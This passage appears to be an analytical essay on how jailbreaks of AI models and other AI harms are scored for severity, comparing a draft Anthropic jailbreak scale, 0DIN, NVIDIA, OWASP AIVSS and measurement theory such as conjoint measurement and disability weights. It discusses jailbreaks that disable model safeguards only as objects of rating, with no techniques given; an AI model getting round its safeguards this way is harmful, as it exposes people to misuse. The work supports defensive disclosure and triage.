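| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Already public |

They add the four ratings, and a table converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical). The scale is meant to be exponential, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the level given by the sum but not lower it.

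*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports published examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless exercise from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. Almost any scoring rule would rank the first above the second, but the choice of rule matters for jailbreaks that rate high on one axis and low on another.

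### When the sum is right

Adding ratings makes sense if they are logarithmic, as on the Richter scale. Anthropic calls the final levels "logarithmic in spirit", but for the sum to make sense, one extra point on any of the four axes must multiply the risk by the same factor, regardless of the other ratings.

Here are two invented jailbreaks. P greatly speeds up expert attackers, but it is narrow and laborious to use, and only a trusted reporter knows about it. Q gives attackers only slightly more help than they could get elsewhere, but it is broad, easy to use and public.

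| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Q has the higher sum, so the table can't give P a higher level than Q, wherever the cutoffs are. Q's three modest advantages on the other axes outweigh P's capability gain at the top of its scale.

That ranking may be correct, depending on how much each point multiplies the risk. If every point triples it, P's risk is 3⁶, or 729 units, and Q's is 3⁷, or 2,187. If a point of capability gain multiplies the risk by ten and a point on any other axis doubles it, P's risk is 10⁴ × 2², or 40,000 units, and Q's is 10 × 2⁶, or 640. In that case P is more than 60 times as serious as Q, despite its lower sum.

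If a point of capability gain multiplies the risk by *k* and a point on any other axis multiplies it by *m*, P is the more serious jailbreak when *k*³ is greater than *m*⁴. If each step on the other axes doubles the risk, *k* only has to be above about 2.5. Someone has to estimate these factors before the sum can show which jailbreak is worse. They can't be taken from the statement that each final level is "several times" as serious as the last, because that describes the output of the calculation. Weights could correct for differences between axes, but not for unequal steps within one.

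The steps on a breadth scale are probably unequal. Anthropic points out that when an attack takes several stages, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. Suppose an attack has four stages and fails if the attacker can't complete any one of them. Extending a technique from two stages to three may help little if the attacker is still stuck on the fourth, but extending it to the fourth lets them complete the attack. How much a point of breadth adds therefore depends on which stages the technique already covers and what the attacker can do alone.

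The axes may also count one weakness twice. Raters are supposed to lower the capability gain score if a technique produces many false leads, because the attacker needs expertise to sort through them. They also lower the ease of weaponization score if the technique takes many retries. Anthropic separates the two by the expertise required, which is in hacking for false leads and in using language models for retries. But a technique that works one time in ten might lose points on both. If each deduction stands for a factor of ten, the technique scores as if it worked one time in a hundred.

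### The stop at zero

A 0 doesn't mean the same thing on all four axes. On a logarithmic axis, a 0 stands for one unit, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. This suits breadth, where a 0 means that the technique works on one vulnerability. But a capability gain of 0 means that the attacker gains nothing, so the total gain across a thousand targets is also zero, which a sum of logarithms can't express.

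The stop fixes this. Without it, a public trick for getting a model to recite textbook material could score 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the same as P. The stop works like multiplying by 0 or 1, so its effect does not depend on the numbers assigned to the other levels.

It also makes the line between capability gains of 0 and 1 the most important on the form. A jailbreak with a gain of 0 is CJS-0, but the same jailbreak with a gain of 1 gets full credit for being broad, easy and public. The June dispute was largely about this line. If weaker models that anyone could use did everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the jailbreak's gain was 0 and scoring would have ended there. An official who thought Fable 5 was much faster or more reliable would have rated the gain higher. The scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have turned an argument about national security into a question people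 could test by giving the other models the same task.

A jailbreak's severity rating can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A model jailbroken into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output gives attackers no gain and the jailbreak's rating drops to CJS-0.

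This approach is right for deciding how to respond today, but it makes levels from different years hard to compare. If a developer's jailbreaks are mostly CJS-3 one year and CJS-1 the next, its safeguards may have improved, or other companies' models may have caught up.

### A level that can only go up

The final level is either the level from the sum or the level reviewers think is right, whichever is higher. Both are on the CJS scale, so choosing the higher one involves no further arithmetic.

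Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level: an output so severe that it requires a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings. The first describes P almost exactly, so the drafters evidently foresaw that a sum can hide an extreme capability gain, and they rely on reviewers to notice it. If P and Q both scored CJS-2, reviewers could raise P to CJS-3, but they couldn't lower Q if the sum had put it too high.

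Suppose the sum gives the right level for 60% of jailbreaks, is one level too low for 20% and one level too high for 20%. Reviewers with perfect judgement would correct every level that was too low and leave the others, so 20% of jailbreaks would be overrated and none underrated. That bias is reasonable if missing a dangerous jailbreak is far worse than overreacting to a mild one. But overreacting also does harm, as when Fable 5's users lost access for more than two weeks.

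The floor also limits how far a developer can play down a problem in its own model. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Gleave writes that labs listen to reports but contest the severity and set the timetable for safeguard updates on their own. Under the draft, a developer could no longer argue for a lower final level, but it could still argue for lower ratings on the factors that produce it. Capability gain is the obvious rating to dispute, because a 0 there ends the scoring.

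Because the levels are exponential, their averages are misleading. Suppose testers find a CJS-1 and a CJS-4 jailbreak in one model and two CJS-3 jailbreaks in another. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second model looks worse. But if each level is five times as serious as the one before and a CJS-1 counts as 1 unit, the first model's total severity is 1 + 125 = 126 and the second's is 25 + 25 = 50. The first model's total is higher whenever each level is at least twice as serious as the one before. Reporting the number of jailbreaks at each level would avoid the problem.

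### Other scores for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A forum of competing developers is better placed than one company to get a scale widely adopted, and wide adoption would have helped in June. But the forum's backing doesn't make the grades easier to combine. In any plain sum of the three, a wide scope can make up for a small capability gain, and someone still has to show that the amount of one needed to offset the other is right.

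The bug bounty programme 0DIN avoids ordinal ratings for most of its score by counting. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four proportions:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

0DIN's score for a jailbreak draws on the shares of AI companies, models and harmful subjects it works on, and on fidelity, the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95.

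The score has a firmer basis than a sum of ordinal levels because its inputs are proportions, such as 3 out of 5, which can't be relabeled as ordinal levels can. The formula is still debatable because it adds breadth to quality. A jailbreak that worked on every vendor, model and subject, but with a fidelity of 20%, would score 7.6 and rank above the example. If 0DIN instead multiplied fidelity by the weighted average of the other three proportions, the example would score 0.52 and the broad but poor jailbreak 0.20. Counting a model as affected only if the jailbreak reached a minimum quality on it would reduce the problem.

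The shares also depend on which companies are on the test panel. If 0DIN added five vendors and the example jailbreak affected none of them, the lower vendor share would reduce the jailbreak's score by 0.75 points, even though the technique hadn't changed. The new vendors' models would also lower the model share.

### NVIDIA's points for duration and surprise

NVIDIA's score from the first section covers AI hazards in general. It is calculated as likelihood × (duration + onset) × (detection + prediction). Likelihood is worth 1 to 4 points, and each of the other four parts is worth 0.5, 1 or 2. The structure is similar to that of the risk priority number and has the same problem with ordinal ratings.

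It also has a problem that better numbers couldn't solve. Suppose a rater scores encouragement of self-harm (the team's harm A) as unlikely, sudden and lasting, and the insulting tone (harm D) as very likely, sudden and brief.

| Finding | Likelihood | Duration + onset | Detection + prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: encouragement of self-harm | 1 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 8 |
| D: mildly insulting tone | 4 | 0.5 + 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 10 |

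The insulting tone ranks higher. NVIDIA's definition of severity covers only how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, so the rater never had to say that one of these behaviours could lead to a death. Changing the points might reverse the order of this pair, but the score still wouldn't account for whether a behaviour could be fatal.

The ranking also depends on how many points each category gets. A hazard that lasts a long time but starts gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for severity, while one that is medium in both duration and speed of onset gets 1 + 1 = 2. The first ranks higher only because the step from the middle category to the top is worth 1 point and the step from the bottom to the middle is worth 0.5. With points of 1, 2 and 3, the two would tie. With 0.5, 1 and 1.4, which keep the categories in the same order, the second would rank higher.

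The points for likelihood are the most likely to be out of proportion to what they measure. In the formula, the top likelihood level counts four times as much as the bottom one. If the levels stood for tenfold steps, as they often do in engineering, the top level would be a thousand times as likely as the bottom. A hazard with the top likelihood and the lowest points for everything else scores 4, while one with the lowest likelihood and the highest points for everything else scores 16. Replacing the likelihood points with these relative likelihoods would change the scores to 1,000 and 16, reversing the ranking.

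### Building on CVSS for AI agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot with the same weakness. In discussing jailbreak scales, Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. Anthropic's four axes describe the technique but not where the model is deployed.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing a score that accounts for more of this. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, builds on CVSS and focuses first on AI agents. It covers jailbreaks and other problems such as data poisoning and agent misalignment, and comes with an interactive calculator.

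A score of this kind combines a CVSS score for the underlying flaw with a rating for features that make the agent more dangerous, such as its autonomy or access to tools. One simple method averages the two. Another raises the CVSS score part of the way towards 10. Suppose flaw X has a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent rated 8 out of 10 for these features, and flaw Y has a CVSS score of 7.0 in an agent rated 5. The last column uses a CVSS score of 8.5 for Y instead of 7.0.

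| Method | X | Y | Y with a CVSS score of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × agent rating / 10 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 9.25 |

X ranks first under both methods. If Y's CVSS score were 8.5, Y would rank first under both, even though Y would still be in the High band and X in the Medium band. The evidence behind CVSS can justify putting Y above X, but not a gap of exactly 2.0. A formula that adds agent ratings relies on the size of that gap.

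If the agent rating counts features, it also needs justification, because a count assumes that each feature adds the same amount of danger, whatever other features the agent has. Access to email and the ability to act without approval may each be tolerable alone, but an agent with both can send a stolen file before anyone notices. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of AIVSS, reports that the project has also integrated decision trees, which can treat such combinations as special cases.

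### What a simulation leaves out

CORTEX, another framework for scoring AI vulnerabilities, simulates uncertainty by recalculating the composite score many times with slightly different inputs. It then reports the spread of results. The spread shows how much the score depends on noise in the inputs, but not how much it depends on the labels, because every run uses the same labels.

Suppose each rating has an 80% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of being one level too high and a 10% chance of being one level too low, ignoring errors that would go off the end of the scale. With the labels 1 to 5, the wrong refund advice (C) has a higher product than encouragement of self-harm (A) in 66% of runs, and a lower product in 33%. The team would conclude that C probably ranks first.

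If the team numbers the severity levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 and repeats the simulation with the same errors, A comes first in over 99% of runs. Each simulation is correct for its own labels, and more runs would only make each percentage more precise. To include uncertainty about the labels, the team could draw new ratings in every run and also new labels, as in the random-label test. The result would depend on how the team drew the labels, but it would show that the comparison between A and C is far less certain than either simulation suggests.

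### Looking the severity up

Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws in its AI systems using a kind of table that security teams call a *bug bar*. A rater identifies the kind of flaw and what an attacker could do with it, then looks up the severity level, from Low to Critical. The rater never adds or multiplies anything, so numbering the levels differently wouldn't change any rating.

An outsider who disagrees with an entry in the table can point to it and say why, which is much harder with a weight or constant that affects every score. But the table doesn't rank flaws within a level. It also rates security flaws rather than harmful content, so it would give no severity level for the team's finding A.

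Anthropic's draft is closer to a bug bar than it looks. Once the cutoffs are fixed, every combination of ratings leads to one provisional level, so the results could be written out as a table. The table would have 135 entries, given five levels for capability gain and three on each of the other three axes. The 27 with no capability gain are all CJS-0, which leaves 108 to check. Experts could review doubtful entries, such as P's and Q's, and change any that look wrong. The sum would then only produce the first version of the table, so its validity would matter much less. Reviewers would also less often need their power to raise levels, because they could correct a recurring mistake once in the table instead of case by case.

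### The case for a rough number

The people who design these scales, Anthropic included, mostly defend them as tools for communication. The newsletter Resilient Cyber adds that jailbreaks will keep coming, citing a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It argues that companies will therefore need a quick way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, as they do for software flaws. In its worst case, every lab and regulator invents its own scale and everyone else has to translate between them, as it says happened in software security before CVSS.

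This is a strong argument for common axes with written descriptions, but a weaker one for adding the ratings. If Anthropic and the government had each published four ratings in June, readers could have seen where they disagreed, while the sums alone would have hidden where. Adding isn't needed for speed either, since looking up a combination of ratings in a table takes no longer than adding four digits. The slow part is finding out what the jailbreak lets an attacker do.

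A sum has the practical advantage that competing companies can agree on four short descriptions and a few cutoffs much sooner than on 108 entries. A rough sum is probably good enough for an early draft that decides which report an engineer reads first, since a mistake wastes a few hours and the engineer can correct it.

People tend to find more serious uses for scores, though. For years the US government set deadlines for fixing software flaws by their CVSS base scores. According to Resilient Cyber, a directive from the cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced that rule with decision trees that also account for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak scale could gain legal force much faster, because its main audience includes the officials who imposed the export controls. If CJS-3 became the threshold for suspending a model, one disputed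 point of breadth could decide whether millions of people lose access.

Who maintains the scale would then matter a great deal. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble winning trust, and suggests moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP. The author's role in AIVSS gives him a stake in that outcome, but the objection is sound, because a developer that both rates capability gain and chooses the existing tools it is compared with can bring a jailbreak down to CJS-0 without breaking the draft's rules.

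## Can harm be measured well enough to justify arithmetic?

Anthropic's sum and the team's product both depend on assumed trade-offs between their axes, such as how much extra reach offsets a one-level drop in severity. People can answer questions about these trade-offs directly, and researchers who study diseases, crimes and business decisions have methods for turning the answers into numbers that support arithmetic.

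### Scales built from rankings

The physicist Norman Campbell objected to measurement in psychology because nobody can join two sensations end to end. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that joining isn't necessary if the things being measured vary on at least two axes. The economist Gérard Debreu had published a closely related result in 1960.

Their theory, *additive conjoint measurement*, starts from a ranking of combinations of severity and reach. For example, a $50 fine for 1,000 people might rank as worse than an insult to 1,000 people. The question is then whether we can give each severity level a number *v* and each reach level a number *w* so that one combination is at least as bad as another exactly when its *v* + *w* is at least as large.

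Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory for people who study decisions with several criteria, build these numbers by using a step on one axis as a ruler for the other. For harms, the ruler could be the step from an insult to a $50 fine:

1. Ask a rater how many people an assistant would have to insult for that to be as bad as fining 10 people. Suppose the answer is 200.
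2. Ask how many insults would be as bad as fining 200 people. Suppose the answer is 4,000. The steps from 10 to 200 people and from 200 to 4,000 are then equal, because each makes up for the same change in severity.
3. Continue until the sequence covers the whole range of reach.
4. Use the steps of reach to measure severity. If an injury to 10 people is as bad as a fine for 4,000, an injury is two steps above a fine.

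Each of this rater's steps multiplies the number of people by 20, so the reach scale is logarithmic. The rater treats a fine as 20 times as bad as an insult, and an injury as 400 times as bad as a fine. Multiplying the number of people by the harm to each would reproduce the ranking exactly. If the answers had been 200, 1,000 and 3,000, that multiplication would put some harms in the wrong order, but adding the values of *v* and *w* would still give the right order.

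The method needs a ranking that is complete and transitive, and that also meets four other conditions:

- *Independence*: if a fine is worse than an insult when 10 people are affected, it must also be worse when 100,000 are.
- *Double cancellation*, a consistency rule for trade-offs between two axes.
- *Solvability*: the levels must be fine enough for the rater to find matches such as the 200 insults.
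- The *Archimedean condition*: enough equal steps must eventually pass any level, however bad.

If all of these conditions hold, severity and reach can both be measured on interval scales with a common unit, and the only free choices are that unit and a zero for each axis. With three or more axes that matter, double cancellation is no longer needed as a separate condition, because independence must then hold for every group of axes, which is a much stronger condition.

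Independence can fail for harms. A rater might think an injury to one person is worse than an insulting tone towards 1,000 people if each happens once, but think the insults are worse if both happen daily, because daily insults amount to harassment. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so which wine is better depends on the meal. They report that many specialists blame such failures on badly chosen axes. The team could try adding an axis for whether the same people are affected each time.

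The theory gives no reason to prefer addition to multiplication. If sums of *v* and *w* rank the combinations correctly, so do products of their exponentials, since *e*^(*v* + *w*) is *e*^*v* × *e*^*w*. With either operation, the numbers need to come from the rater's trade-offs instead of from the digits on a form.

### Checking a table of harms

Suppose another rater ranks nine combinations from 1 (mildest) to 9 (worst):

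| Harm to each person | 10 people | 1,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting reply | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $50 fine | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Injury needing hospital care | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. To check double cancellation, we take two of the rater's judgements. Fining 10 people is worse than insulting 1,000 (3 against 2), and injuring 1,000 is worse than fining 100,000 (8 against 7). If the harms have additive values, then

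*v*(fine) + *w*(10) > *v*(insult) + *w*(1,000)

*v*(injury) + *w*(1,000) > *v*(fine) + *w*(100,000).

Adding the two lines puts *v*(fine) and *w*(1,000) on both sides, where they cancel. This leaves

*v*(injury) + *w*(10) > *v*(insult) + *w*(100,000).

The rater must therefore rank an injury to 10 people above an insult to 100,000, and does so (6 against 4). The values 0, 3 and 6 for the harms and 0, 2 and 4 for the numbers of people reproduce the whole table.

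If the rater had swapped those two ranks, the ranks would still rise along every row and column, but no choice of labels or weights would make a sum or a product agree with them. A rater might rank them this way if they think that insulting 100,000 people becomes a public scandal, so that reach matters more for insults than for injuries. A rating form can't reveal such a conflict because it has no questions about combinations.

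The ranking limits the possible sizes of the gaps between levels but doesn't determine them exactly. Values of 0, 1 and 3.5 for 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people fit the table as well as values of 0, 2 and 4. In the first set, the step from 1,000 to 100,000 people is two and a half times the step from 10 to 1,000, while in the second the steps are equal. In both sets, going from a fine to an injury is a bigger step than going from 1,000 to 100,000 people. More levels and more comparisons would narrow the possible gap sizes further.

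Bouyssou and Pirlot add that double cancellation isn't always enough for larger tables with a limited number of levels. An exact test then involves a long series of similar conditions, but a computer can instead check whether any set of values satisfies all the judgements. If none does, it can look for the set that contradicts the fewest judgements.

Raters also make mistakes, so one violation doesn't show that the values don't exist. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer suggest examining every three-by-three table inside a larger one and reporting what share of the testable ones violate double cancellation. The team's five-by-five table of severity and reach contains 100 such tables.

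Perline and colleagues also compared the conjoint approach with a Rasch model, which estimates the gaps between levels. They used nine yes-or-no facts about each of 490 released prisoners, such as whether the person had a job. One program searched for the best additive scale and another fitted the Rasch model. The two gave almost the same values, with correlations of 0.997 for the people and 0.985 for the facts. However, in a stricter check, the values for six of the nine facts differed between people with low and high scores, so the agreement between the programs did not guarantee that the data met the assumptions.

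### Measuring seriousness by disagreement

It is easier for people to say which of two harms is worse than to find exact matches. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone asked students to compare crimes this way. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, including arson, libel and vagrancy, and had them underline the more serious one in each pair.

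Thurstone treated disagreement as information about distance. If 90% of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, but only 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. To turn percentages into distances, he assumed that each crime's seriousness varies from one judgement to the next along a bell curve. The share of people who call crime *k* worse than crime *a* then depends on

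(*k* − *a*) / √(σₖ² + σₐ²),

where *k* and *a* are the average seriousness of the two crimes and the σs are the spreads of their bell curves.

The results can be checked against the votes. Seduction, then a crime, had a value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, while forgery had a value of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. The formula gives 0.94 for this pair, which predicts that 83% of the students would judge seduction worse, and 82% did. For some other pairs, the predictions were off by up to 8 or 9 percentage points.

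Many researchers now use a similar model, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds multiply. Suppose 80% of the team's raters say that encouragement of self-harm (A) is worse than the wrong refund advice (C), odds of 4 to 1, and 60% say that C is worse than the insulting tone (D), odds of 1.5 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 that a rater will call A worse than D, or about 86%. If only 65% do, the three results don't fit on one scale of this kind.

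Thurstone put the zero of his scale at vagrancy, the offence that the students thought least serious. Because that zero is arbitrary, the scale is at best an interval scale, and multiplying its values by a number of victims would not be meaningful.

A deeper problem with inferring distances from disagreement is that raters also agree more when harms are easier to compare. If 95% of raters say that a $60 fine is worse than a $50 fine, the odds are 19 to 1, and the Bradley-Terry model puts the two fines further apart than A and C. Yet nobody thinks that $10 is a bigger difference in harm than the one between bad refund advice and encouragement of self-harm. Votes measure distance best when the harms are about equally hard to compare, and a team should check its scale against some direct questions about trade-offs.

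### Weights for diseases and crimes

The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, has gone furthest in solving the problem of the arbitrary zero. It gives each health problem a *disability weight* between 0 for full health and 1 for death. Researchers can then multiply the weight by the number of people affected and the years they live with the problem, and add the result to the years lost through early deaths.

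A panel of ten experts produced the first large set of weights by evaluating 483 health states for the 1996 study, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. The online article *Disability Weights* describes how experts meeting in Geneva agreed on weights for 22 conditions by discussing "person trade-offs", questions about how many people with one condition would balance a given number with another. They then set weights for several hundred other conditions by comparing them with these 22. Nine more groups of experts repeated the exercise, and their average weights correlated well with the Geneva ones. Critics still objected to letting so few people decide, and the recent weights are based on answers from more than 60,000 members of the public.

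Most questions in those surveys are paired comparisons of hypothetical people with different health problems, which researchers scale much as Thurstone did. In the others, called *population health equivalence* questions, people compare health programmes, such as one that prevents 1,000 deaths and one that prevents a larger number of non-fatal illnesses. The paired comparisons give the spacing between health problems, and the programme questions help place them between full health and death, which gives the scale a real zero and allows the weights to be multiplied.

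*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* used this design with 37,318 people, each of whom answered 15 paired comparisons and three questions about programmes. The weights ran from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. If these weights are taken literally, a year with that injury is as bad as a year of mild anaemia for 177 people. But with the two weights at opposite ends of their 95% intervals, that number could be as low as 59 or as high as 842.

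Researchers disagree about how widely people share these judgements. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reported "strong evidence of highly consistent results" across cultures. The Japanese weights also correlated highly with the global ones, but they differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 health states. A high correlation shows that people largely agree about which problems are worse, but multiplication also depends on how many times worse they are, and people agree less about that.

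The method used to derive disability weights matters too. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (2016), Ock, Ahn and colleagues included "full health" and "being dead" in the paired comparisons so they could leave out the questions about programmes. They compared the results with those from a rating line and from gambles. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* (Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues, 2022) notes that an earlier review found considerable variation in how researchers derive the weights.

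An AI team could borrow a disability weight when a finding leads to a recognised health problem, such as a bout of severe depression. Disability weights measure only lost health, so there is none for an insult or a lost refund. Nor is a disability weight higher when someone caused the harm carelessly or the victim was a child.

The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang sought ratios more directly in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They asked people to give offences numbers in proportion to their seriousness, so that an offence they judged twice as bad got twice the number. Stevens had measured loudness the same way. Sellin and Wolfgang's index gives 26 points for a death, 7 for an injury that puts someone in hospital and 1 for a minor injury, and adds up the points for each crime.

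By this index, 27 minor injuries are worse than a killing. Few people would accept that, which suggests that the numbers people give when asked are too close together at the severe end of the scale. Someone can be sure that a killing is worse than a bruise without knowing reliably how many times worse. Trade-off questions avoid some of this difficulty because people have to choose between outcomes, and can see when a ratio implies a choice that is absurd.

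### Utilities, gambles and swings

The standard method for scoring options on several axes comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). It produces a *multi-attribute utility*, a number used to rank both outcomes and gambles between them. A higher number normally means a better outcome, but for harms it is simpler to assign 0 to the mildest outcome and 1 to the worst.

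Each axis first gets its own utility scale from 0 to 1. To find the utility of severity level 2, a rater compares that level with a gamble between level 5 and level 1. If the rater judges a certain level 2 harm to be as bad as a 5% chance of level 5 and a 95% chance of level 1, level 2 has a utility of 0.05.

Combining the axes requires two kinds of independence. *Preferential independence* means that the ranking of combinations on some axes doesn't depend on the levels of the others, as in conjoint measurement. *Utility independence* is the same condition for gambles. For instance, the 5% above should stay 5% whether the behaviour reaches ten people or a million. If every group of axes is utility independent of the rest, the overall utility *u* must satisfy

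1 + *Ku* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂)(1 + *Kk*₃*u*₃).

Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the utilities on the three axes. Each *k* is the utility of an outcome with one axis at its worst and the others at their mildest, and *K* is the constant that makes the worst possible outcome score exactly 1. If the *k*s add up to 1, the formula reduces to a weighted sum:

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k*₃*u*₃.

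Comparing two gambles that have the same recurrence shows whether the sum is appropriate. In the first, a coin toss decides between a severe harm to many people and a mild harm to few; in the second, between a severe harm to few and a mild harm to many. Under the sum, the gambles are equally bad, because severe and mild, and many and few, are equally likely in both. Most people would probably consider the first worse, since only it could produce a severe harm to many. If so, the *k*s add up to less than 1 and *K* is positive, which means the axes reinforce each other.

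Like the team's product, this formula uses multiplication, but the numbers it multiplies are utilities that people supplied by answering questions. The team could renumber its severity levels as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 without changing any score, because people's answers are based on the descriptions of the levels, not their numbers.

The *k*s come from *swings*. The rater imagines a finding with every axis at its mildest level and picks the axis whose rise to its worst level would add the most harm. That swing gets 100 points, and the rater judges the other swings relative to it. The rater isn't asked whether severity is more important than reach, a question that Bouyssou and Pirlot say "makes no sense". Importance depends on each axis's range. If the top reach level changed from "over 100,000 people" to "over 100 million", the swing in reach would add much more harm and need more points, even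 though nobody's values had changed.

Likewise, readers can judge whether the weights in existing AI schemes are reasonable only by looking at the descriptions of the steps on each scale. For example, Barnett and colleagues weight severity at 0.65 and magnitude at 0.35, which makes one step of severity worth about 1.9 steps of magnitude.

### Scoring the four findings

In an invented example, the team's raters give 100 points to the swing in severity, 40 to the swing in reach and 20 to the swing in recurrence. Based on their answers to the questions about gambles, severity 2 is at 5% of the full swing, reach 3 and 4 are at 30% and 60%, and recurrence 2 and 3 are at 20% and 50%.

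| Finding | Severity points | Reach points | Recurrence points | Sum | Utility from the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: encouragement of self-harm | 100 | 0 | 4 | 104 | 0.34 |
| B: wrong tax deadline | 5 | 24 | 10 | 39 | 0.14 |
| C: wrong refund advice | 5 | 12 | 4 | 21 | 0.07 |
| D: mildly insulting tone | 0 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 0.05 |

The last column needs one more answer. The raters say that a finding with the worst severity but the mildest reach and recurrence is as bad as a 30% chance of the worst level on all three axes, with the mildest level on all three otherwise. That makes *k* 0.3 for severity and, in proportion, 0.12 for reach and 0.06 for recurrence, and *K* comes to about 6.84. For A, the formula gives

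1 + 6.84*u* = (1 + 6.84 × 0.3 × 1)(1 + 0)(1 + 6.84 × 0.06 × 0.2) = 3.30,

so *u* is 0.34.

A comes first by both methods because of the answer about the size of the severity swing. If the other answers stay the same, A leads in the sum as long as that swing is worth at least 32 points, and falls behind C only if the swing is worth less than 13. In the full formula, B would overtake A only if the 30% fell below about 12%. The other answers affect the ranking much less. For example, B would lead in the sum only if severity level 2 were worth more than 70% of the full swing, instead of 5%.

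The team now knows that ranking A third, as its products did, would require believing that raising severity from the mildest level to the worst adds less than a third as much harm as raising reach from the lowest level to the highest. Anyone who disagrees with the ranking can dispute that one comparison.

With only four findings, the team could skip the formula and use a method that Bouyssou and Pirlot call *even swaps*. C has ratings of 2, 3 and 2. The team asks how severe C would have to be to remain equally bad if it reached as few people as A does. If the answer is level 3, C is equivalent to a finding rated 3, 1 and 2. A, rated 5, 1 and 2, is more severe than that and equal on the other axes, so A is worse than C. A similar question lets the team compare A with B. However, each new finding needs new questions, whereas a scoring formula can handle thousands of findings.

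### Can people give reliable answers?

The approach depends on the quality of people's answers. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that assessing trade-offs is difficult and prone to biases, and that decision analysts seldom use the ruler method because it relies on imaginary cases and exact matches. An error in the first match also carries over into every later step. Answers to questions about gambles have other biases, such as giving too much weight to certainty.

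A team can reduce the problem by asking raters about the same trade-off in two ways. If the swings imply that a fine for 1,000 people is worse than an injury to one, the team can ask the raters directly whether they agree. It can then report a range instead of a single score. In the example, the severity swing could be from 32 to several hundred points without changing the order, so even quite unreliable answers would be good enough. Avoiding the questions would leave the trade-offs unchecked.

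Disagreement between people is harder to deal with. Thurstone's students put all four sex offences on the list above every property offence, but a panel of bankers or a later generation might not. Averaging people's weights can produce weights that no one in the group holds. However, people who disagree about weights may still agree about priorities. If one rater gives the severity swing 50 points and another gives it 200, both put A first. When the weights do change the order, a group needs methods that work without agreed weights.

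Catastrophes are the hardest case for the method, because the scale has to cover everything from a small fine to mass death. Suppose the top level of severity is a million deaths, and a rater values preventing each death at $10 million. A $50 fine is then as bad as a 1 in 200 billion chance of the top level, which is too small a chance for anyone to judge. A chain of easier comparisons would help, from a fine to an injury, from an injury to a death, and from one death to a million. But if each of the three comparisons could be wrong by a factor of three, the final result could be wrong by a factor of 27.

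Some people also refuse to make the trade. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm that compares investing in software with investing in cocaine, where no profit might be large enough to make up for the damage to its reputation. Someone may similarly hold that no number of insults is as bad as a death. This ranking violates the Archimedean condition, which requires that enough repetitions of a lesser harm eventually match a greater one, so no additive scale can represent it. The team could put fatal harms in a separate class and use the scale only within each class. It would then have to accept that a tiny chance of one death outranks any amount of lesser harm, or set a probability below which the rule doesn't apply.

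### Estimating probabilities and losses for AI

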